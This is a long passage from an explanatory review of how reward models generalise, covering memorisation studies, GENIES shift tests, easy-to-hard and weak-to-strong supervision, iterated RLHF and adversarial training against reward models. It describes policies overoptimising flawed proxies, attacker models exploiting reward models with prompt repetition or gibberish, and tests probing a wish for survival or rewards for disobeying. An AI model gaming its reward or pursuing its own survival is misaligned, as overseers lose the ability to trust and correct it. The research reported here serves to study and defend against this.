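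The datasets that Le and colleagues used differ in how answers were labelled. Anthropic's helpfulness dataset records which of two answers a person preferred. HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of answers on several qualities. Among the harmlessness datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF records which answer was judged safer, while RAIL's labels are based on a list of criteria for responsible AI. The inputs also differ. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (short pieces of text) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's dataset. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

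The drop also differed greatly between categories. With gold labels, changing datasets lowered agreement by 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on another dataset even did better than those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The Llama model trained on RAIL agreed with PKU-SafeRLHF's labels 96.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, with 95.3% and 88.1%. The two datasets' labels evidently follow similar criteria, and something about training on PKU-SafeRLHF produced a worse scoring rule.

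These tests can also miss shortcut features. In all three helpfulness datasets, the preferred answer is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs, so a model that had learned to favour length would keep a slight advantage on each of them. The same rule would fail on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset where the preferred answer is longer only 34% of the time. But Le and colleagues never tested a helpfulness model on a harmlessness dataset, and such a test would have mixed the effect of the shortcut with that of an obvious change in what annotators wanted.

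Models that lose a little pairwise accuracy on a new dataset also get worse at choosing among several answers. In a follow-up test, Llama models trained on weak labels had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 53.6% of the time, while those trained on the other two datasets succeeded 45.2% and 44.2% of the time. Random choice would succeed 25% of the time.

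### What reward models memorise

Accuracy on a new dataset shows how much a reward model loses, but not which rules it learned. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for those rules by asking which labels a reward model can predict only after training on them. For a pair in which a person preferred answer A to answer B, they define counterfactual memorisation as

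$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(A \succ B) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(A \succ B) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

where each average is over reward models trained on different subsets of the data. Suppose models that trained on a pair give the preferred answer a 90% chance, and models that didn't give it 30%. The memorisation is then 0.6. If the figures are 95% and 90%, it is only 0.05, because the models could mostly work out that preference from other pairs.

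Estimating these averages takes many training runs. For each of two datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models from the same 1-billion-parameter language model. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. The team held out all of a user's pairs together, so a model could not learn that user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest. The datasets were PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs with answers from 21 language models, and Community Alignment, which supplied 137,000 pairs with answers from a single model.

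To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers measured how the two answers in each pair differed, for instance in length, emotion, politeness and whether the answer refused the request. They also included the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from these features, and used a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed. The features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

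First, the reward models memorised easy pairs. PRISM's users rated each answer from 1 to 100. When a pair's two ratings were far apart, training on the pair greatly raised the reward model's confidence in the higher-rated answer. But when the pair was held out of training, a wide gap made little difference to that confidence unless the gap was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they think a good reward model should learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

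Their training method may have contributed to this. For PRISM, they changed the loss to demand a wider gap between scores when the user's ratings were further apart, which directly encourages high confidence on those training pairs. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where they made no such change. But that dataset has no ratings, so they had to estimate how clear each preference was from cases where different users saw the same prompt.

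The second pattern involved how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the identity of the language models that wrote the answers was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models were not given these models' names, but they could detect each model's style and strongly favoured some styles over others. When a user preferred an answer from a model that usually lost, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had been trained on that pair. They also did worse when the same model had written both answers, which suggests that they relied partly on which model wrote each answer.

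This shortcut is often right, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking. It would be less useful for a new language model with an unfamiliar style, or for comparing two answers from the same policy, as in best-of-n sampling.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on held-out pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the reward models had memorised a trait specific to them. These users may instead have wanted different answers. They made up about 14% of the sample, so a reward model that learned mainly from everyone else could easily predict their choices badly. In that case, more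 labels from people like them would fix the problem.

The third pattern was that the reward models relied on simple rules that usually work. They favoured longer, more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. They predicted held-out pairs well when the preferred answer fitted these rules. When someone preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models usually predicted this correctly only if they had trained on that pair. In a separate analysis that automatically grouped PRISM pairs by how their answers differed, the preferred answers in the most heavily memorised group were brief, sometimes just one word.

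One remedy in the earlier example of correctness and length was to pair short correct answers with long wrong ones. These results suggest that a reward model can memorise such pairs as exceptions and go on favouring length elsewhere. Whether this happens probably depends on the number and variety of the pairs.

The results also suggest that cleaning a dataset by removing heavily memorised pairs as probable mistakes would also remove some of the most useful labels. A mislabelled pair and a correct pair that breaks the usual rule look the same on this measure, because the reward model can predict either one only after training on it. Someone would have to read the pairs to tell them apart.

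Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data to study memorisation, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably see less of it. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results. The researchers point out that their analysis finds associations and does not prove that any feature caused a reward model's judgement. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

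### Judgements that survive paraphrasing

Other evidence suggests that reward models respond to more than surface features. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they give a particular user what that user wants. Each question came with a list of points that the user who asked it cared about. A language model wrote one answer that addressed these points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer an average of at least 4.3 out of 5 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. For covering the user's points, they gave the answers that addressed them about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

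Ma and colleagues then had another language model paraphrase every answer. They tested six ordinary reward models on both versions, and accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. If these reward models had depended on particular phrases, paraphrasing should have lowered their accuracy by much more.

This result fits the perfect accuracy of explicit models on paraphrased statements of agreement. Razin and colleagues' explicit models lost nine points on chat, which seems harder to reconcile with it, but that figure averages paraphrases with French and Spanish translations, and the translations may account for much of the loss. The kind of pair probably matters too, because a paraphrase can easily blur a small difference in quality but won't make an answer address a question it ignored.

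Paraphrasing doesn't rule out every shortcut, because a long answer usually stays long after rewording. Ma and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on style alone. One used only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of", and another used features such as length, punctuation and average sentence length. The classifiers picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style is not enough to solve the test. But the six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% on the original answers in the paraphrase experiment, so style could in principle account for much of their advantage over guessing. The classifiers did have an advantage over the reward models, because only the classifiers were trained on this benchmark.

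Scoring models can also misjudge personal preferences because they lack information about the user. Without any such information, Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the main results, reached at most 75.9% accuracy in any subject area. When Ma and colleagues gave it the user's history and a list of the points the user cared about, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Similarly, the simulated feeding robot failed because its reward model couldn't see the food.

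General reward models became less accurate when they were given a user's past questions in raw form, a format they don't normally receive. Ma and colleagues trained another model to first turn the history into a list of what the user probably wants. With this list, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often gained a little more.

Larger models were not reliably better at this task. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, a family of reward models, was less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas. Ma and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on a separate set of chat preferences, and the ones built on a 3-billion-parameter language model scored about 10 to 14 points higher than the ones built on an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger proxies usually did better in the experiments with a known judge, but in those experiments the test answers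 came from the same source as the training answers.

Accuracy on an unseen dataset is also a poor predictor of which reward model will train the best policy. The smallest InternLM2 model was the least accurate of the six reward models on the benchmark, but it produced the second-best policy when Ma and colleagues used each of the six to train a small language model on similar questions, with no KL penalty. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was 72% accurate on questions about society and culture, but the policy trained with it scored 0.02 out of 1 on those questions for giving users what they wanted, down from 0.14 before training.

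## Accurate labels for easy cases only

People can label some behaviour reliably and other behaviour hardly at all. A programmer can usually tell whether a ten-line function works, but may have no idea whether a new encryption scheme is secure. As Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, even doctoral students and graduates can get up to 40% of very specialised physics questions wrong. A developer who needs to score hard cases can train on accurate labels for easy ones and hope that the scoring model generalises, or can collect poor labels that cover the hard cases.

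### The GENIES tests

Researchers cannot directly test a scoring model on behaviour that nobody can label. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, therefore built 69 analogies. Each analogy pairs two labelled datasets that differ in subject, difficulty, language or some other respect. They trained a reward model on the first dataset and tested it on the second. Every example contains an instruction with one good response and one bad response, and ChatGPT wrote many of the responses. The main model was Meta's LLaMA-30B, released in early 2023.

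A reward model can fail the test because it learned the wrong rule, or because the underlying language model lacks the knowledge. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues trained another copy on up to 650 examples from the second dataset, using the best of seven training methods, and took its accuracy as what the model was capable of. If the second dataset contained a giveaway, such as a phrase that always accompanied the right answer, they used a cleaned version for this step. Their measure, called elicitation, is

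$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the first dataset}}{\text{accuracy after training on the second dataset}}$$

A reward model trained only to judge Python programs ranked 84% of pairs about US history correctly. Its elicitation, the ratio of this accuracy to the accuracy from training on history itself, was 87%, which implies that history training would have given about 97%. This ratio slightly overstates how well the training transferred, because guessing already gets 50%. Measured from 50%, the programming labels gave about 73% of the improvement that history labels would have given. Training on easy Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles in intelligence tests, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

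Clymer and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned what it means to follow an instruction, using examples in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually goes with it. The baseline in the table uses no labels. It picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability, which is the one more like internet text.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Baseline | Accuracy after training on the test's own kind of data |
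|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | The instruction asks for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Programming | The instruction asks for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Maths | The prompt offers a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Programming | Questions about common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
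| Puzzles | The user makes a mistake that the answer could repeat | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The last column shows that the same language model could learn every one of these distinctions from a few hundred suitable labels, so it didn't lack the ability. But it usually didn't learn them from labels on other subjects.

Across all 69 shifts, the reward model tended to do well where the baseline did well (a correlation of 0.7). It agreed with the baseline on 70% of test pairs and with the correct labels on only 66%. So the reward model's choice was slightly easier to predict from which response looked more like internet text than from which response was better.

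Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence for two explanations of the reward model's mistakes. One is that probable text was a shortcut feature in the training data, since bad responses are often odd. The model's mistakes overlapped only slightly more with the baseline's when this shortcut had worked better in training. The other is that reward models pick up features that were common in pretraining, such as an agreeable, helpful persona, because these are easier to find.

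### Why six of the hardest shifts failed

Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 varied shifts, picked because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the results overstate how often scoring models fail. Their figures imply an average accuracy of roughly 55% for ordinary fine-tuning. The best of the seven methods, mass mean shift, reached roughly 62%. It averages the model's internal activations over good responses, subtracts the average over bad ones, and scores a new response by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. Even this method stayed near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

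The paper doesn't name the six, but its detailed results point to these:

- requests for a wrong answer
- offers of a reward for disobeying
- questions about common misconceptions
- questions that test for a wish for survival or influence
- pairs of good answers, after training on pairs of poor ones
- Reddit comments, where the task is to predict which got more upvotes, after training on maths

The first four have much the same cause. The training data mixed ordinary instructions with exam questions, and the response that followed the instruction was usually also true, helpful and typical of what people write. A scoring rule based on any one of these qualities would therefore fit most of the labels. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, the reward model chose the wrong answer only about 10% of the time, as we'd expect if it had learned to reward correct answers whatever the instruction.

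In the pairs of good answers, the better answer was usually the less probable text, and mass mean shift picked it only about 35% of the time. Evidently, whatever distinguishes a poor answer from a terrible one did not help to tell excellent answers from good ones.

The Reddit test may be a bad one. A student who checked a sample of its labels agreed with them on only 14 of 23 pairs, and a model seems unlikely to learn much about upvotes from maths problems.

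A seventh case shows how much the training method matters. The preferred response was always the shorter one in one dataset and always the longer one in its partner. A model trained on the first dataset with ordinary fine-tuning got almost every pair in the second wrong, while one trained on the same labels with mass mean shift got about 60% right.

These models are old, and Clymer and colleagues compressed them to four bits per parameter, which probably reduced their accuracy somewhat. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on the changes of subject and difficulty but no better on the tests of specific misgeneralisations. The larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with the baseline's. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict how a 2026 model would do.

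Some of the same problems appear in later models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) worked with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. One of their methods trains an activation probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, where the labels are certain to be right, and then applies the probe to harder material. They compared this method with several that use no labels.

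The prompt asked whether each comment by a politician or other public figure was factually correct. The answers from the probe and nearly every other method matched the comments' political leaning better than their accuracy. On maths problems, most methods lost over 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation usually lowered results by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how prominent the irrelevant feature is to the model.

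The probe did much better at detecting malicious computer commands. It scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter version. The methods that didn't use labels never exceeded 75% when they trained on data with few or no malicious examples, the kind of data a developer would usually have.

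### How far easy labels go on hard questions

A change of difficulty is a milder shift than most of those in GENIES, and it's the one that matters most to a developer whose annotators can't judge the hard cases. Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data can provide. If a model answers a share $U$ of hard questions correctly with no training, $E$ after training on easy questions and $H$ after training on hard ones, the supervision gap recovered is

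$$\frac{E - U}{H - U}$$

With invented figures of 50%, 58% and 60%, easy training recovers 80% of the gap.

The experiments used four question-answering datasets, on science, maths and general knowledge, and six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Llama-2-70B, with eight or ten worked examples in its prompt, recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. The results were similar for most other methods, including a linear classifier that is itself a scoring model, since it scores each possible answer and picks the highest.

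Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, high-school examples were about as good as college ones. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples still recovered 57%.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition maths problems from the three easiest of five levels, mostly with labels for each step of a solution, and then used them to judge solutions at every level. They can be used for weighted voting, in which the policy writes many solutions, the reward model scores them, and the final answer with the highest total score wins. With 34-billion-parameter models and 1,024 solutions per problem, this reached 52.5% on the full test. Majority voting without a reward model reached 46.0% at best, though with only 256 solutions. The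 advantage over majority voting was greater on the hard levels.

Reinforcement learning produced weaker results on hard problems. In one set of runs, a 7-billion-parameter policy started at 28.2% on easy problems and 12.2% on hard ones. Training on easy problems with a simple check of the final answer raised these scores to 42.0% and 14.1%. When Sun and colleagues added the reward model and trained the policy on hard problems too, the scores rose to 45.4% and 14.9%. The extra gain on hard problems was about two questions out of 262. The reward model did no visible harm on hard problems, but most of the improvement came on easy problems, the kind that had labels.

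The gains were clearer in programming. A reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. Compared with writing a single program, this raised the share of problems solved completely from 6.0% to 10.7% at interview level and from 1% to 3% at competition level.

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing that has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two scores. They sorted each benchmark into ten levels, trained Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on neighbouring levels. When the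 training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes made a model worse.

The disagreement with Hase and colleagues is partly about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty have little relation to what is hard for language models, so questions that are hard for people may include many that are easy for a model. The human measure is arguably the relevant one for a developer deciding what to label, because the problem is data that people can't label. But the mismatch also means that Hase and colleagues tested an easier kind of generalisation than their study's name suggests.

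The starting models and training methods differed too. Kordi and colleagues began with models already tuned to follow instructions, so there was less left to gain, and they fine-tuned all the parameters on as few as 76 questions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on simpler graph problems improved on harder ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, and improved most with reinforcement learning. Both later studies tested models that answer questions rather than score them, so neither contradicts the finding that scoring models generalise to harder problems better than the models that solve them.

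### Poor labels on the hard cases

Noisy labels on hard cases can still be the better choice if the noise is mild. Hase and colleagues tested this by adding wrong labels to high-school and college science questions and training their linear classifier on each set, assuming that annotators make twice as many mistakes on the hard questions. Easy labels gave better results on hard test questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. With fewer errors, the hard labels were at least competitive. When hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones was the better choice more often than not.

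A 20% threshold shouldn't be taken as a general rule. The classifier had only 160 training examples, so random mistakes had little chance to average out. Real mistakes on hard questions are probably not random, since people tend to fall for the same plausible wrong answer. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that the most accurate classifier came from many poor labels, a few good ones or a mixture of the two, depending on the budget and the task.

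Weak-to-strong training, the setup that Le and colleagues used, is the main way of studying this second choice. A small model, the teacher, stands in for people and labels data for a larger model, the student. Researchers then take the gap in accuracy between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels, and measure how much of it the teacher's student closes. The score is 0% if the student only copies its teacher and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

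Student models often outperform the teacher models that label their training data, but less so when the task is to judge answers. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described the original experiments at OpenAI, in which larger students improved well beyond their teachers on ordinary language tasks. On reward modelling, the curves were "mostly flat". If people are like small models in this respect, a powerful reward model trained on their labels would judge answers little better than they do. Leike warned that this is only an analogy, because people may make different kinds of mistakes from small models.

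The teachers in these experiments, like those of Le and colleagues, were trained on the kind of data they labelled. That may help to explain why Le and colleagues' labels lowered accuracy by only about one point. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained teachers on one kind of image and had them label another, as a radiologist might have to read scans from an unfamiliar machine.

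| Images | Teacher | Student | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student closed about 61% of the gap without a shift, but less than 2% on average on the three shifted datasets. In a separate test with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, the student did worse than its teacher on 11.

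In the last column, the student was trained on the same animal photographs in both cases, and correct labels doubled its accuracy. So accurate labels can help a great deal when they're on the inputs the model will be used on and the available labeller is unreliable on those inputs, though that is also when they're hardest to get.

Jeon and colleagues propose a partial remedy called RAVEN, which uses several teachers. The student first learns from the examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it continues to train. With three teachers, RAVEN closed 16% of the gap on average, which is a clear improvement but leaves most of the gap open. Without access to any correct labels, the student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher.

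They also ran a test on preferences, in which teachers trained on helpfulness judged harmlessness. The ordinary student covered 22% of the distance, compared with 23% when the teachers were trained on harmlessness. But the student had three times as much data in the shifted case, so the shift may still have done damage. The students were policies trained directly on the preferences, and GPT-4o judged their answers, so the test provides little evidence about reward models.

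### Does the model already have the right concept?

People who favour clean labels on easy cases often argue that pretraining has already given the model concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so a few labels are enough to pick out the right one. Leike described an extreme version of this hope, in which developers collect some human feedback and the model learns human values from it. Leike expected many in the audience to doubt this, and had doubted it too, but thought researchers should test it.

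The easy-to-hard results support the argument. Ten school questions can't teach a model college chemistry, so Hase and colleagues must have drawn out knowledge the model already had. They also checked whether the examples merely taught the answer format. Trivial questions in the same format gave different results from real ones, which suggests that the content mattered. It's also hard to explain how comparisons between numbers could help detect malicious commands unless the model has some fairly general representation of truth.

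The opposing argument is that even if the model has the right concept, training may not select it. If people label only the claims they can check, "true" and "what a careful expert would believe" receive identical labels. The two differ only on claims that experts get wrong, which nobody could label. This is the same underdetermination problem as in the mathematics, except that here the missing comparisons may be impossible to collect.

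Most of the evidence for the hopeful view doesn't refute this objection. Experts write the answers to college exam questions, so a model that learned to predict expert opinion would do just as well on them as one that learned to recognise truth. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark has the same limit, since a model could do well on every task by imitating human judgement. Both sides would therefore predict high recovery of the supervision gap.

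Where an experiment does separate neighbouring concepts, the result seems to depend on which concept is more prominent in the model. Correctness in maths and programming is apparently prominent enough that easy labels are enough to identify it. It was less prominent than political leaning in the public figures' comments, and following instructions was less prominent than being helpful in GENIES. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme case. Its method uses no human labels and searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to the model. The method did no better than guessing when the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun. Any language model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated that this was the criterion.

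Clymer and colleagues tested how much guidance a model needs by replacing a few training examples with examples from the test's own dataset. Replacing six out of 650 was often enough to transform the result, which fits the hopeful view. But they had to know which distinction the reward model was missing and be able to label it correctly. The preference for short answers was also much harder to remove. It persisted even when 10% of the training examples favoured the longer response, although the model's training loss fell almost to zero. Clymer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised those examples and kept its general preference for short answers.

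## Collecting labels where the scorer is likely to fail

A few well-chosen examples can repair a reward model, as in the GENIES tests. But developers usually don't know which distinction the model is missing, so they have to find the inputs it gets wrong before anyone can label them. The methods for finding these inputs change which inputs get labels, not how carefully people label them.

### Labelling what the optimised policy writes

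The most direct method is to repeat RLHF in a loop. The developer optimises a policy against the reward model, has annotators label pairs of answers from the new policy, retrains the reward model with those labels, and optimises again. If the old reward model overrated some kind of answer, the optimised policy produces many answers of that kind, so the new labels cover the answers that the reward model scored wrongly.

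Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran this loop at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models were least reliable among high-scoring answers, which were scarce in the data, so they collected new comparisons of answers from their latest policies roughly every week. With the amount of data held fixed, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained partly on the newer data to one trained only on the original data.

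Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the loop using a 7-billion-parameter judge whose scores counted as the true scores. In each of four rounds, the judge labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. With the first round's proxy, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Each round helped less than the one before, and the gains began to level off after the third. A little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

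Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but it also required training on four times as many labels. Proxies trained only on the latest round's labels had no more labels than the first proxy and still avoided the collapse, so the improvement came at least partly from which answers the judge labelled. Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy, which would have shown how much of the remaining advantage of pooling comes from quantity.

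The loop worked best when each round restarted from the original policy. When each policy continued from the previous one, early damage was hard to undo, and the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The reward model also started from scratch each round, unlike in Tien and colleagues' failed trial on simulated robots.

The loop may not settle down. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model, one that would stay the same if the developer retrained it on the outputs it had encouraged. The theorem requires that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in those outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the best one.

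Four rounds with very small models took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor. With human annotators, the developer must also pay and wait for new labels in every round.

### Asking about pairs on which plausible scorers disagree

Active querying tries to get more from each label. The developer keeps several scoring models that all fit the existing labels, and asks annotators about the pairs that would best tell them apart. The usual measure is information gain. If $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the first item winning, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, then

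$$\text{gain} = H(\text{average of } p_i) - \text{average of } H(p_i)$$

The table shows three possible pairs and two models.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

A label on the middle pair would not help to choose between the models, since both predict roughly even odds. For the last pair, the models make confident, opposite predictions, so a single label would be strong evidence against one of them.

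*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this on six small gridworld tasks with planted shortcuts. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In attempts where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a reliable sign of success, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water. Each method could collect 300 comparisons, or 600 on the two harder tasks.

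Choosing pairs by information gain did no better than choosing them at random. Its average result was lower on four of the six tasks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Combining information gain with sorting did help. Chen and colleagues spent part of the budget on random pairs and the rest on placing selected attempts in a single ranked list. Sorting saves labels because each new position implies many comparisons that nobody has to make. A ranked list of 20 attempts gives the order of 190 pairs.

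In a separate set of 25 runs, this method failed twice and random querying failed six times. Information gain without the ranking failed six times, and ranking without active selection failed four times. These counts are too small to show much about how each part contributes. On one task, random querying needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the ranked list was with 300. But the labels in these experiments were nearly free of noise. The method could be fragile with noisier labels, since one wrong answer during sorting can misplace an attempt and produce a series of wrong comparisons.

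Active querying can also miss mistakes that all the plausible models share. If every model has learned to reward calm water, they agree on the pairs that would expose the mistake, so the estimated information gain for those pairs is close to zero.

### Training a model to find failures

A developer can also search for failures deliberately. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to do so in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, and results are scored from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then comes within 0.01 of the best possible average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce that mouse.

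An adversary could instead choose the mazes to maximise regret, the gap between the mouse's result and the best possible one. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will pick mazes with the cheese somewhere the mouse doesn't go. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable against this adversary is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any other mix of mazes. The theorem is about policies, not scoring models, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes. The equivalent assumption for a scoring model would be that the failures the adversary finds are labelled correctly.

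*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) built such a search for language models. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. The attacker's reward is the target's score minus 8 to 12 times the second model's score. Without this heavy weight, the attacker mostly finds answers that both models score well, though to different degrees. In the paper's test with a known judge, weighting the two scores equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

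The attack also worked on three leading public reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, human annotators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the one it had outscored. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so a list of one model's failures may not help much in repairing another.

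To train a more robust reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary answer as better. No person checks these labels. They add about 1,000 such pairs, retrain from scratch and attack again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. The best true score they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before going wrong.

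Ordinary accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another. The procedure took 672 hours of A100 time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Like active querying, it also tends to miss errors that the reward models share, because the attacker gets little reward for an answer that both models overrate.

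### Pairs that separate quality from shortcuts

Developers can sometimes stop a scorer from relying on a shortcut without finding each failure it causes. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this by making new comparisons from existing data, pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts. It labels an answer written for the actual prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and labels two answers written for other prompts as a tie.

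The ties resolve the earlier example of correctness and length. Neither answer in a tied pair addresses the question, so both have $x_1 = 0$. If one is long and the other short, the gap between their scores is $w_2$, and a tie requires $w_2 = 0$. The original pairs fix the sum of the two weights, so $w_1$ then takes its correct value. Nobody had to write or label a short correct answer, or suspect that length was the problem.

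But this argument need not hold for a neural network, which can learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic and still favour long answers when they are relevant. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the ties made little difference to the policies they trained, so most of the benefit presumably came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one, whatever their lengths.

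The original dataset had 700,000 comparisons, and the rules produce 14 new pairs for each. Liu and colleagues discarded many that the ordinary reward model already handled well, then trained on 2.4 million pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, perhaps because learning to reject irrelevant answers doesn't help a model spot a wrong step in a proof.

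The effect on selection was larger. With best-of-64, the average chosen answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training answers. The new reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to select answers that began with this phrase.

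*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that creates new answers instead of reusing old ones. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them while changing the others as little as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, labeled by whether the rewrite made the answer better or worse. Because a clearer answer may also be longer, Crome also presents some of these pairs with an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

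The table gives pairwise accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models with 9 billion parameters. The reWordBench test alters prompts and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

| Training data | New pairs from the training dataset | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
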